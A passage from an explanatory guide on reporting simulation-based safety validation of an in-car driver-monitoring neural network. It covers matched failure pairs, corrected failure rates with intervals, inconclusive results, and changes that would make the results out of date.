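| Simulated results | 4,000 failures, with counts for each condition |
| Matched pairs | 30 failures in both, 20 missed failures, 8 simulated-only failures and 942 correct in both, from 50 drivers |
| Corrected rate | 5.2 per cent, with an interval of 3.4 to 7.0 per cent that allows for repeated images of each driver |
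| Exposure | Source and uncertainty of each value |
| Severity | What the car does after each type of failure, and who could be hurt |
| Separate data | Faces and drivers used for training, for adjusting the simulator and for the final test |
| Gaps | No simulated masks, and no real drivers over 75 |

The report should give counts as well as percentages, because "60 per cent of real failures predicted" means much less if it refers to three of five failures than to 300 of 500. It should also say when the manufacturer finalised the claim and the failure criterion, because the reader needs to know if, for example, the limit moved from 5 to 6 degrees after the first results.

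Some tests will be inconclusive. If the claimed limit were 6 per cent instead of 8, the interval of 3.4 to 7.0 per cent would include it, and the result should be reported as unresolved. The manufacturer could then collect more matched pairs, improve the network or restrict the conditions in which the system operates.

The report should list the changes that would make its results out of date. Lambertenghi and colleagues note that retraining the network, replacing a sensor model or changing the vehicle can affect some claims and leave others valid. For example, moving the cabin camera by ten centimetres would require new matched pairs, but the manufacturer could still use its records of how often drivers turn their heads.
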